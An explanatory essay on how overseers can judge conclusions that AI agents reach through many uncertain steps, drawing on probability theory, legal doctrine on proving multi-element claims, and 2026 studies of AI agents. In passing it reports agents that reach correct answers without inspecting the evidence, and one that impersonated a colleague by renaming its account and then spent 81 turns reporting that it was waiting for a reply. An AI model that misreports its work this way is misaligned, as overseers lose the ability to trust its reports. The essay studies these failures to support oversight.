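# Judging conclusions that AI systems reach through long chains of uncertain reasoning

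## What an overseer sees when an AI system reasons in many steps

An overseer is the person or body that decides whether to accept or act on a conclusion that an AI system reached through many steps, some or all of them uncertain. Overseers face this decision when people give an AI system an investigation or a large programming task and get back an answer with a record of the work. The overseer can rarely repeat that work, and usually has only the conclusion, part of the record, and little time.

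One part of the record is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. It reads like a person's working notes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, states that chains of thought often correlate with a model's high-level reasoning but are not guaranteed to reflect its internal computations perfectly.

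An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, for example by running code or searching files, and reacts to what it finds. A common design is a loop, which *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) describes as thought, action and observation. The model reasons, calls a tool, receives a result, and uses that result when it reasons next. The full record of one run, including its reasoning, actions and observations, is called the trajectory. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent finishes by writing that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

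How much an overseer can inspect varies. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four places to look: the model's internal activations (the traces of its computation), its chain of thought, its actions on the outside world, and the messages that agents send one another. Outsiders may not have access to all four. For example, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal chains of thought, because it fears that publicity would pressure them to tidy the text.

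### Two pieces of long AI work from 2026

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had to decide whether to accept about a million lines of new code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude, about 64 at a time at the peak, translated Bun into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Nobody could read that much code closely in the time, so Sumner relied mostly on what the finished program did. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not affect. Other copies of Claude, which saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong, looked for faults. Sumner merged the rewrite once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests had really run. At that point Sumner was confident enough to commit to the new version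 but not to release it.

Users and developers later found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages and behaves differently, which is the kind of fault that a line-by-line comparison of old and new tends to miss. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is an interested party's account.)

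Many conclusions come with no such test suite. At Meta, an agent called Diviner investigates failures in the company's large computer systems and reports likely causes to the engineers on duty, who decide what to do. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent that keeps a list of hypotheses, sends workers to gather evidence on them, and typically reaches a conclusion in about 15 minutes. Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that Meta scored and gave a useful direction in 60%. An AI judge did the scoring against outcomes that engineers had reviewed, and experts audited its records. In more than half of these cases, then, the engineer received a partial or wrong answer and had to work out which it was.

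Ghosh and colleagues give an example of the judgement this takes. When a service begins to reject requests soon after a software change, the timing strengthens the case that the change caused the problem but does not prove it. If engineers undo the change and the service fails to recover, the case weakens. Probability theory provides a way to measure how much each observation strengthens or weakens the case.

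### Probability and odds in small numbers

Suppose a company reviews 100 incidents. Software updates caused 20 of them, and all 20 happened within an hour after an update. The other 80 had other causes, but because updates are frequent, 40 of them also happened within an hour after an update.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The usual notation is P(A | B), read as "the probability of A given B", and the definition is:

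P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

An update had run shortly before 60 of the incidents and had caused 20 of those 60. Given that an update had just run, the probability that it was to blame is therefore 20/60, or one third. The reverse probability, that an update had just run given that one was to blame, is 20/20, or 1. Confusing these two probabilities is common enough in court to have a name, the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates it with an expert who testifies that 5% of unconnected people would match the blood at a crime scene. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that a defendant who matches is 95% likely to have left the blood. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises that to about 17%.

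Two claims are independent when learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The claims in the example are not independent, because the probability that an update was to blame rises from 20/100 to 20/60 once the company learns that one had just run. To find the probability that two claims are both true, someone multiplies the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first. They can use the plain probability of the second instead if the claims are independent.

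The trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles shows what can go wrong when people multiply probabilities without checking that they are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard (1 in 10) and a moustache (1 in 4), to get 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted the couple, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict in 1968 because beards and moustaches may well go together and because the frequencies had not been reliably estimated. A British paediatrician made the same mistake at the trial of Sally Clark. He squared a figure of 1 in 8,543 for one sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two, although a family's genes or surroundings could predispose both children to sudden death. A court eventually reversed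 her conviction too.

Evidence is easier to handle as odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so for the 20 incidents in 100 that updates caused, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1/4. The likelihood ratio measures the force of a piece of evidence: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A recent update was certain to appear in the record when an update was to blame and appeared half the time when it was not, which gives a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. Bayes' rule in odds form joins the two:

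posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Prior" means before considering the evidence, and "posterior" means after. The posterior odds are 2 × 1/4, or 1/2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, 0.5/1.5 or one third, which matches the answer from counting. This conversion works only when the two hypotheses exclude each other and leave no third possibility. It works for "the update did it" against "the update did not do it", but not for "the update did it" against "a failing disk did it".

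A further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, provided that its ratio is calculated given the earlier evidence. Suppose engineers undo the update and the fault persists. If the probability of the fault persisting is 0.1 when the update was to blame and 0.5 when it was not, the ratio is 0.2. The odds then fall from 1/2 to 1/10, and the probability from one third to about 0.09.

Some diagnostic tools already report something close to a likelihood ratio. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes one that shows engineers how often each clue appears in failed and in successful operations. One server address appeared in 15.3% of error logs and 0.0% of success logs, and the tool reported the ratio as infinite. A count of zero in a finite sample does not make an event impossible, so the ratio should not be taken as literally infinite, which would override any prior odds. The ratio also helps locate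 the errors without explaining their cause.

### The damaged customer records

A software company might find damage in its customer records soon after sending out an update, and ask an AI agent to find the cause. The agent reads the logs, queries the database, and concludes that the update damaged the records. Its argument has five steps, each with a probability that is conditional on the earlier steps being right.

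| Step | Claim | Probability given the earlier steps | One way it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The log times are right | 0.95 | A server's clock was an hour out |
| 2 | The update ran before the damage began | 0.9 | The damage is older than the first complaint |
| 3 | The update wrote to the damaged table | 0.9 | It only read from the table |
| 4 | Nothing else wrote there in that period | 0.8 | An employee ran a script by hand |
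| 5 | The update caused the damage | 0.9 | A failing disk corrupted the table |

The overseer must decide whether to withdraw the update from every customer. Waiting allows more damage if the update is at fault. But if something else is the cause, withdrawing the update removes any fixes it contained and leaves the real cause in place while everyone believes the problem is solved.

The probabilities in the table are degrees of belief based on the available evidence, so they can apply even to something that either happened last Tuesday or did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars who apply probability to legal proof interpret such figures this way. Each figure is also conditional on the earlier steps being true. For example, the 0.9 for step 2 assumes that the clock was right, and if it was wrong, the order of events would be very uncertain. The probability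 that all five claims are true is therefore the product of the five figures.

Step 4 has the lowest figure because it is a claim that something did not happen, and the agent's evidence for it is a search that returned nothing. The same problem arises in real investigations. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an empty result counts as evidence only if the query had the right target, time range and permissions. A query that timed out establishes nothing about the table, but a hurried reader may confuse it with one that ran and found nothing, since both can look blank.

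### Three questions about one conclusion

The overseer of the damaged-records case could ask whether each step is right, whether the whole argument is sound, or whether the conclusion is true. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Checking a single step is the easiest of these tasks. Someone can compare the server's clock with another clock without having any view about the update. Engineers seem to value being able to check steps this way. The first engineers to use the *Log-Insight* tool hesitated to act on AI-written summaries during serious outages. They said they overcame this hesitation because they could verify individual clues before acting on the full report. Each check took under 30 seconds.

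Yet every step can be right while the argument fails, because the steps do not connect. The update may have written to the customer table in a test copy of the database, for example, while the damage is in the live one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues argue that no single step was a familiar kind of model error and that the damage came from how the steps connected. This slightly overstates the case, since most reviewers would object to the renaming on sight. The misdirected message is a better example, because it looks ordinary to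 anyone who has lost track of who was supposed to receive it.

Here, an argument is "sound" if its steps are well founded and together support the conclusion as strongly as the agent claims. Because the steps are uncertain, this standard is weaker than soundness in deductive logic, which guarantees a true conclusion. An overseer may accept a sound argument in this weaker sense, act reasonably on it, and still turn out to be wrong.

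A chain with a faulty step can also reach a true conclusion. The clock in step 1 could be wrong and the update could still be the cause. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) measured how often agents reach a true conclusion without the evidence for it. They planted faults in working databases, so they knew the real cause and a path of evidence leading to it, and recorded which items each agent inspected. In one case, a dashboard showed daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table was supplying the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents identified that table as the cause. One had inspected the rates and the payments and traced the error through them. The other guessed after reading only the dashboard figure and a log.

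Across seven commercial models, agents found the right cause 48% of the time on average. On average, 18% of their correct answers were unsupported, meaning the agent had inspected less than half of the accepted evidence. The true share could be lower, since Kwok and colleagues recognised only one path of evidence per case and an agent may have found another. It could also be higher, because an agent may open the right table without basing its answer on it. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites a similar gap in another test, OpenRCA 2.0, where 76.0% of agents identified a correct faulty service but only 61.5% followed a verified path to it.

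Whether to withdraw the update depends on whether the conclusion is true. An overseer can ignore the other two questions when the conclusion can be tested directly, as Bun's rewrite largely could be. Kwok and colleagues could mark answers right or wrong because they had planted the faults themselves. The overseer of the damaged records has no known answer to check against, and so has to judge the conclusion mostly by the steps and how they fit together.

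Evidence law is relevant to this position because it requires a party to prove each element of a case to the required standard. Legal scholars and philosophers have long disputed whether that standard should apply to each element separately or to the case as a whole. In the early twentieth century, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore devised charts that can help assess whether an argument is sound by showing which item of evidence supports or weakens which claim on the way to the final conclusion. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of claims joined by arrows with probabilities attached, let an overseer compute how doubt about the clock in step 1 changes the probability that the update caused the damage.

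## Why several likely claims can make an unlikely whole

Each of the five steps in the argument about the damaged customer records is probably right, with probabilities between 0.8 and 0.95. The whole argument is less likely to be right than any single step because it depends on all five, but readers can easily assume it is about as likely as its steps. The same mistake is at issue in the legal dispute over proof of several elements, where a plaintiff may barely prove each element.

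### The conjunction paradox

The elements of a legal claim are the facts that a plaintiff must prove in order to win. Someone who sues for negligence may have to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the plaintiff suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. The usual standard of proof in civil cases is the "preponderance of the evidence", which many scholars interpret as a probability above 0.5. The paradox arises from three assumptions:

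1. A plaintiff who proves each element to a probability above 0.5 wins.
2. A plaintiff wins only if the whole claim has a probability above 0.5.
3. The probability of the whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its elements.

*The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) gives the example of a plaintiff who proves three elements to a probability of 0.6 each. The product of the three is 0.216. The plaintiff wins under the first assumption but loses under the other two, because the claim is more than three times as likely to be false as true.

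Jurors almost never multiply probabilities, and Schwartz and Sober know of no study showing that the paradox leads to wrong verdicts. The dispute is about what it should mean to have proved a claim with several parts. Each proposed solution drops or changes at least one of the three assumptions.

### Whether proving every element is enough

Schwartz and Sober give up the first assumption, as the legal scholar Dale Nance had suggested in 1986. On their view, a plaintiff must prove every element to win, but this is not enough, because the claim as a whole must also be more likely than not. A whole claim can never be more probable than any of its parts. Checking the elements one by one is therefore a quick way to find claims that fail, though a claim that passes may still be improbable.

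Schwartz and Sober read model jury instructions from 55 jurisdictions to see whether American courts treat proof of each element as enough. The instructions clearly did so in 11 of 47 civil sets and 15 of 45 criminal sets. The count depends partly on how one reads words like "each" and "all", and some courts complicate matters by giving jurors a list of yes-or-no questions about the elements. Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that proving each element is enough, because a widely used instruction has jurors judge each element and never the whole.

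When the probabilities of four elements are multiplied, a plaintiff must prove each to about 0.84 on average for the product to exceed 0.5. Many people feel that this is unfair to plaintiffs. Schwartz and Sober reply that it follows from arithmetic, and that a plaintiff whose whole story is probably false has no good complaint about losing.

Another legal scholar, Richard Friedman, makes an argument that supports them. Lawyers can describe negligence as two, three or four elements without changing the facts or the evidence, so the probability of the claim cannot depend on how they divide it, but the result of a test applied only to each element does. A claim with a probability of 0.36 fails as a single element but passes if someone divides it into two independent elements of 0.6 each. An overseer who accepted any AI argument whose steps all passed some threshold would have the same problem,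 because an agent could pass more easily by writing smaller steps.

### What dependence allows

The third assumption is true as stated only if the elements are independent. Otherwise the product has to use conditional probabilities. Schwartz and Sober argue that in most legal claims these are higher than the unconditional ones, because the elements support one another. If the probability of fault is 0.95 given that the defendant's conduct caused the harm, then causation needs a probability of only about 0.53 for the product to exceed 0.5.

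How much difference can dependence make? Suppose one claim has a probability of 0.7 and another 0.6, and imagine 100 similar cases. The first claim is true in 70 cases and the second in 60. Since 70 and 60 add up to 130, both must be true in at least 30 cases. They cannot both be true in more than 60, because the second claim is true in only 60. The general rule is:

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

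(If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.) The probability that both claims are true is therefore between 0.3 and 0.6, and it is 0.42 if the claims are independent. It reaches 0.6 only if the first claim is true whenever the second is. It falls toward 0.3 if the claims tend to exclude each other, as can happen when each explains the same clue differently. Schwartz and Sober say little about this last case, perhaps because the parts of a plaintiff's story usually fit together.

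Dependence between claims can bring the probability that all of them are true closer to the probability of each one, but it doesn't always make them equal. If three claims each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from zero to 0.6, and estimating it requires knowing how the claims are related.

### The MIN rule

Clermont replaces multiplication with the MIN rule, under which a set of claims is as well supported as its least supported member, so claims at 0.7 and 0.6 combine to 0.6. A plaintiff who proves each element therefore proves the whole, and the paradox disappears.

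Clermont defends the rule by distinguishing beliefs from odds. Odds divide everything between true and false. A belief, in Clermont's sense, measures how far the evidence has established a claim, and some belief can remain uncommitted. On thin evidence, a juror might believe a claim to degree 0.4, disbelieve it to degree 0.2, and leave the other 0.4 uncommitted. Clermont would let the plaintiff win on that element because the juror's belief exceeds the juror's disbelief.

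The MIN rule comes from fuzzy logic, which deals with statements that can be true to a degree. If Tom is tall to degree 0.7 and smart to degree 0.6, it seems reasonable to call him a tall, smart man to degree 0.6. Multiplying to get 0.42 would make him a worse example of the combination than he is of either quality. Clermont argues that we should treat past events the same way when nobody can know them for certain. He points out that historians accept stories consisting of ten or more facts, each believed to degree 0.9, although multiplying ten such figures gives only about 0.35.

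The historical example is weaker than it looks because the facts in a good history support one another. The probability of each fact given the others is usually well above 0.9, so the product is well above 0.35, and a historian can accept the story without rejecting the product rule.

Schwartz and Sober also object to how Clermont applies the rule. In one of Clermont's examples, Tom is 60% likely to be the person who did something, and that person is 70% at fault. Clermont concludes that Tom has a 60% chance of being legally at fault. Schwartz and Sober reply that this assumes 70% fault is enough for liability, and so treats the 70% as 100%. Once fault is certain, the product rule also gives 60% (60% × 100%). They add that although fault may be a matter of degree, Tom either was the person or was not.

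The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable* started much of the modern debate, had reached a similar rule by a different argument. He argued that ordinary probability describes how often repeatable events happen, whereas courts reconstruct events that happened once. He proposed a different, "Baconian" kind of probability, under which a combination of claims is as probable as its least probable member. His criticism influenced many legal scholars, but Schwartz and Sober report that his alternative did not win general agreement. His premise is also doubtful, since people can have degrees of belief about single events and test whether those degrees are accurate over many such events.

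This kind of testing matters more to an overseer than to a court. Clermont says that odds are irrelevant to past facts because nobody will ever learn the full truth about them. He keeps the product rule for predictions, such as those a judge makes when deciding on a preliminary injunction. But people often find out whether an AI system was right. If a company withdraws an update and the damage continues, it has learned something about the agent's conclusion. Suppose an overseer accepts 100 arguments, each with three independent steps that are right 60% of the time. About 78 of those arguments will contain a false step. Under the MIN rule, the overseer would expect only 40, and would expect the same number if each argument had 300 such steps.

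Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, extends the distinction to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some are probably wrong. Clermont considers both attitudes rational, because one is a belief and the other a probability. An overseer could likewise reasonably believe each claim in a long AI report and think that some are probably wrong. But the decision whether to act still depends on the probability that a step that matters is wrong, and the MIN rule does not provide that probability.

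### Comparing rival accounts

Some scholars change the second assumption instead. The legal scholar Edward Cheng, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would have courts ask whether the plaintiff's account is more probable than the alternatives. With independent elements at 0.7 and 0.6, there are four possible accounts:

| Account | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both elements are true | 0.42 |
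| Only the first is true | 0.28 |
| Only the second is true | 0.18 |
| Neither is true | 0.12 |

The plaintiff's account is the most probable of the four, so the plaintiff wins. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that this comparison splits the defence into three parts. A defendant needs only at least one element to be false, which has a probability of 0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12, or 0.58.

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, also legal scholars, argue that jurors compare the two sides' explanations of the evidence as wholes, judging how coherent, complete and simple each is, and only then ask whether the better explanation contains the required elements. This seems to describe how people think about trials better than multiplying probabilities does. It also allows a plaintiff to win with a probability below 0.5. In one of their examples, the plaintiff's case has a probability of 0.4 and each of two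 defences has 0.1.

Schwartz and Sober ask what accounts for the remaining probability of 0.4 in such cases. It must belong to explanations that neither side presented. The plaintiff with three elements at 0.6 has an explanation with a probability of 0.216. For that to be the best explanation, the defendant's must be at 0.215 or less, which leaves about 0.57 or more for explanations that nobody mentioned. If most of those favour the defendant, the court will often be wrong. A defendant may also win without offering any explanation. Schwartz and Sober imagine a man who blames a drug for his stroke. The manufacturer offers no other cause but attacks the methods of the man's experts, and the jury may find for the manufacturer on that basis.

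Investigating agents such as Meta's Diviner also rank hypotheses, which can help engineers decide what to check next. But the top hypothesis may be more likely false than true, especially when the list might omit the real cause. An overseer therefore needs to know how much probability the agent has left for causes it did not consider.

### Juries, litigants and likelihood ratios

Other defenses of courts that do not multiply probabilities rest on how trials work. The legal scholar Saul Levmore relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, which concerns groups whose members are each more likely to be right than wrong. If three people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right about 65% of the time, and larger groups do better. Agreement among many jurors may therefore justify more confidence in an element than any one juror has, which could make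 up for the failure to multiply.

The size of the benefit depends on how independent the jurors are. Twelve jurors who heard the same misleading witness may all make the same mistake, and several copies of one AI model may be even less independent. The argument also doesn't apply to a single judge or overseer.

In *Litigation and the Product Rule*, De Mot and Miceli (2015) examine how the rule affects what each side spends. In their mathematical model, a plaintiff and a defendant decide how much to spend on each of two independent issues, knowing how strong each issue is but not how the court leans. When the court decides the issues separately, the plaintiff's chance of winning equals the product of the two strengths. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the plaintiff wins 48% of the time. If the court also multiplies the probabilities of the two issues, the plaintiff wins less often.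 This result depends on two opponents who respond to each other's spending, and it concerns the chance of winning, not the chance that the claim is true.

The statistician Philip Dawid defends the use of probability by looking at how strongly evidence supports a claim instead of the claim's final probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that several independent testimonies can together support a combined claim more strongly than any one of them supports its own part. Suppose two independent claims each start at a probability of 0.5, and separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises each to 0.6. The likelihood ratio for the combined claim is about 1.69, which is higher than the ratio for either part. But the evidence raises the combined claim's probability only from 0.25 to 0.36, still below that of either part, so Dawid's result does not remove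 the paradox.

Even comparing ratios does not always favour the combined claim, because, as Urbaniak has shown, the combined ratio can be lower than the individual ones. If the evidence for one claim has a ratio of 10 and the evidence for the other has a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is about 4.6. Whatever the ratio, an overseer deciding whether to act also needs to know how probable the conclusion was before the evidence was considered.

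### How people combine claims in practice

Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, ran four online studies of how ordinary people combine the elements of a legal claim. In the first, 766 participants read about a man who bought a house and sued the seller for describing its plumbing as excellent. The evidence was either strong or weak, and the buyer had to prove either two elements or four. On average, participants gave the buyer's case a probability of 82% when the evidence was strong and 53% when it was weak. The number of elements made almost no difference, with averages of 66% for two and 68% for four.

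The second study tested whether the wording of the instructions mattered. Irvine told some of the 93 participants to find for the buyer if all the elements were proved. The others received an instruction that left them free to reject the claim as a whole. In the first group, 57% found for the buyer, compared with 54% in the second, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

In the third study, Irvine gave 251 people the probabilities directly. Each person judged 12 cases with two elements, which the instructions described as independent, and Irvine then identified the method that best fitted each person's answers. The results were as follows:

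| Method that fitted best | Participants |
|---|---|
| Averaging the two probabilities | 139 |
| Multiplying them | 21 |
| Using the lower one | 20 |
| Using the higher one, or always the first or the second | 26 |
| No consistent method | 45 |

A short lesson on probability helped a little. Of the people who saw it before the cases, 12% multiplied the probabilities, compared with 4% of those who saw it afterwards. In four of the cases, the probability of each element was above 50%, but the product was below 50%. About two thirds of the participants decided for the plaintiff in all four.

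The fourth study, with 399 people, replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat likely". Irvine asked 124 of the participants to put their own number on each element as they went along. Of those, 75 averaged their numbers and 6 multiplied them. For 94 of the 124, the elements conflicted with the product at least once, and 79 of those 94 followed the elements every time.

Averaging is a worse mistake than using the MIN rule, because it can give an impossible answer. One of Irvine's cases had two elements, with probabilities of 40% and 90%. Their average is 65%, but the whole cannot be more probable than its 40% element, however the two are related. Since they were independent, the right answer was 36%.

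Irvine's participants worked alone and had little at stake, so a jury that deliberates or an engineer who reads incident reports every day might do better. Still, an overseer who sees a confidence figure beside each step could easily average the figures without noticing. Showing the calculated product as well would be safer.

### What the five steps are worth

The figures for the damaged records show how much the method matters. Averaging the five figures gives 0.89, and the MIN rule gives 0.8. The product is:

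0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.55

Each of the five figures already assumes that the earlier steps are right, so their product already accounts for dependence between the steps. Schwartz and Sober use dependence to argue for a higher product for legal elements, but that argument would apply here only if the figures were wrong. An argument that looked about 80% or 90% secure is only slightly more likely than not to be right at every step.

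But the overseer wants to know whether the update caused the damage, and it could have done so even if the agent's argument is wrong. The probability that the first four steps are all true is about 0.62, so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.38. In that case, the chance that the update was the cause depends on which step is false. If the update ran after the damage began, or never wrote to the table, it is almost certainly not the cause. If the clock was wrong, the order of events is unclear and the update could easily be the cause. If something else also wrote to the table, the update is one of several possible causes.

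The following table uses rough guesses for these cases. It sorts the possibilities by the first step that fails, so that none counts twice.

| First of steps 1 to 4 to fail | Probability | Probability that the update is still the cause | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.616 | 0.9 | 0.554 |
| Step 1 (log times) | 0.050 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Step 2 (order of events) | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 (update wrote to the table) | 0.086 | 0 | 0 |
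| Step 4 (nothing else wrote there) | 0.154 | 0.33 | 0.051 |

The last column adds up to about 0.63. These guesses imply that when one of the first four steps fails, there is still a probability of about 0.2 that the update is to blame. If that figure were 0.5, the conclusion's probability would be about 0.75. If it were zero, the conclusion's probability would be 0.55, which is the product of the steps' probabilities. That product is therefore a lower limit on the conclusion's probability, as long as the figures for the steps are accurate.

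### How legal elements differ from steps of reasoning

In a legal claim there is nothing to add to the product in this way, because the elements together make up the claim. A plaintiff who fails to prove causation has no negligence claim, even if everything else is true. The steps of an argument, however, are reasons for believing its conclusion, so if one turns out to be false, the overseer has one less reason to believe the conclusion, but it may still be true. Facts used to prove an element are more like steps, and courts have separate rules for them.

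Legislators and judges also fix the elements of a legal claim before a case begins, and Schwartz and Sober say that most claims have between two and ten. Nobody fixes the steps of an AI argument in advance. An agent may report the same investigation in five steps or in fifty, and its full trajectory may contain thousands. If a conclusion needed 100 separate claims to be true, each would need a probability of about 0.993, given the earlier ones, for their joint probability to exceed 0.5.

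Few conclusions depend on every step the agent took. An agent may have opened files that turned out to be irrelevant, corrected its own mistakes, or confirmed the same fact in two different logs. Multiplying the probabilities of all these steps would make the conclusion look far weaker than it is. The overseer first has to work out which steps the argument would fail without.

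## When each step must be proved: links and strands in legal proof

Courts have long disagreed about how firmly a party must prove the steps that lead to a conclusion. Some have refused to accept a conclusion that rests on more than one uncertain step, while others apply a standard of proof only to the conclusion. The High Court of Australia takes a middle position, in which how firmly a step must be proved depends on whether the argument would fail without it.

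### The rule against resting an inference on an inference

The strictest approach is the inference-upon-inference rule. According to USLegal's *Inference-on-Inference Rule Law and Legal Definition*, a party must clearly establish a fact before a court may draw an inference from it, so one inference cannot support another. Wigmore attacked the rule in his treatise on evidence, arguing that hardly any trial could proceed under it. For example, when police find that a murder suspect's gun has been fired, a jury infers that the suspect fired it, and from that infers that the suspect's bullet killed the victim.

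A Florida appeal court stated a milder version in *Commercial Credit Corp. v. Varn* (1959). If no reasonable inference contradicted the first inference, the court could treat it as an established fact and base a second inference on it. This is still demanding for a civil case, where the plaintiff only has to show that the final claim is more likely than not. Two steps with a probability of 0.8 each would give the conclusion a probability of 0.64, which is enough to win. But the first step would probably fail the Florida test, because a one-in-five chance of being wrong leaves room for a reasonable alternative.

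L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who proposed "Baconian" probability, believed that courts generally require proof beyond reasonable doubt for the first inference in a chain. He argued that a theory based on multiplying probabilities could not explain why. The requirement makes some sense, because doubt that a party removes at the first step cannot weaken the later ones. But Tillers (2010), who revised part of Wigmore's treatise, objects in *My 1983 Comments on Circumstantial Evidence and "Inference-on-Inference"* that most legal authorities state no such requirement. He adds that other evidence can support a chain at a later point, so the conclusion may be firmer than the inference it started from. On this view, a court should ask only whether all the evidence together proves the final claim to the required standard.

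The Supreme Court of Mississippi found a better reason to distrust long chains in *Masonite v. Hill* (1934). A man waded into a creek 40 to 45 miles below a factory that made building boards, felt his skin burn, and sued the company. Justice Griffith counted six inferences in the man's case:

1. The water caused the injury.
2. The water contained a poison.
3. The poison had entered the creek recently.
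4. It came from a large discharge.
5. The discharge came from the factory, which was the newest large source.
6. The factory's waste, harmless when it left the plant, had turned harmful on the way downstream.

The only support for the sixth inference was the injury itself, so the argument assumed part of what it had to prove.

Griffith allowed inference upon inference, since courts relied on it every day, but set two limits. The conclusion had to remain a "safe and dependable probability", and a party could not use a chain of inferences to establish what it could reasonably have proved directly. State chemists would have tested the water for little or nothing. Because the man had not asked them to, the court presumed that a test would have hurt his case, and he lost. This rule is harsh on someone who may not have thought of suing until the water had flowed away. It is easier to justify for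 an AI agent, which can often run the decisive test itself and attach the result.

Courts across the United States have since repudiated the rule. As Baruch, Fisher and Fisher (2023), in *Knives Out*, report, the federal appeals court that covers Texas abandoned it in 1980 and the state's highest criminal court did so in 2007. The Texas Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, has been inconsistent, and some lower courts still reject a case once they have counted two inferences. (*Knives Out* is a call for abolition by three practising lawyers.)

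Counting inferences is a poor test because, as with the elements of a legal claim, the count depends on how someone divides the argument. Tillers points out that any conclusion of fact rests on many inferences and assumptions, often unstated. An overseer who rejected AI conclusions for having too many steps would favour agents that left steps out.

### Links in a chain and strands in a cable

In *Chamberlain v The Queen (No 2)* (1984), which concerned the alleged murder of a baby, two judges of the High Court of Australia wrote that a jury may not infer guilt from a fact unless it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the fact exists. A majority held that the jury should not have relied on traces of baby's blood in the accused's car, because the defence had raised doubts about the blood tests. Hamer's *The Continuing Saga of the Chamberlain Direction* describes the uncertainty that followed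 in the lower courts, where judges struggled to tell a "fact" from an "inference".

The High Court restated the law in *Shepherd v The Queen* (1990). Justice Dawson used a metaphor from Wigmore's treatise to distinguish the links of a chain from the strands of a cable. If an intermediate fact is an indispensable link in the reasoning towards guilt, the judge may need to tell the jury to find it beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence consists of strands, the judge should not give this instruction. Shepherd was appealing against a conviction for conspiring to import heroin. Undercover police officers said they had overheard him taking instructions, accomplices implicated him, and the prosecution said that financial transactions involved the proceeds. Dawson thought the jury should consider all of this together, without having to settle any one part first.

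Justice Deane had drawn much the same distinction in *Chamberlain*. Deane wrote that if a case depends on four matters, each must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, and even minimal doubts about each combine into a much larger one. But if any one of 200 matters would show guilt, it would be absurd to make the jury disregard every one that was only probable. Another judge, Roden, gave the example of three facts, each 90% probable. The probability of the case is below 73% if it needs all three facts, but 99.9% if any one of them is enough. Both figures assume that the facts are independent, and the second can be far too high if they share a source of error. Still, a jury that ignored every fact less than 95% probable would disregard all three, whether the case needed all of them or only one.

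Few strands would prove guilt on their own. Hamer gives the example of a murder suspect who is one of four people named in a rich victim's will. On this evidence, the probability of guilt is at most one in four, or odds of 1/3. Two additional independent strands, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise the odds to about 33 and the probability to about 97%.

The *Shepherd* rule about links follows from the standard of proof for the conclusion, since a conclusion cannot be more probable than a fact it depends on. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means, for illustration, a probability of at least 0.95, each link needs a probability of at least 0.95, and usually more if there are several links.

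### A fact that is partly a link and partly a strand

*Shepherd* is harder to apply to evidence like the blood in *Chamberlain*, which can be more than one strand among many without being indispensable. Suppose a prosecutor has other evidence of murder, but the only detailed account of the killing places it in the car. Without the blood, the other evidence still counts, but the account that explained it is much weaker.

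The way to handle such a fact is to ask how probable guilt would be if the fact were false. Let *p* be the probability that the blood was there, *a* the probability of guilt if it was, and *b* the probability of guilt if it was not, taking all the other evidence into account. Then:

P(guilt) = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a conviction requires a probability of at least *s*, and *s* lies between *b* and *a*, the blood needs a probability of at least:

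p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The following table shows the result when *s* is 0.95 and *a* is 0.98.

| Probability of guilt if there was no blood (*b*) | Lowest acceptable probability for the blood (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

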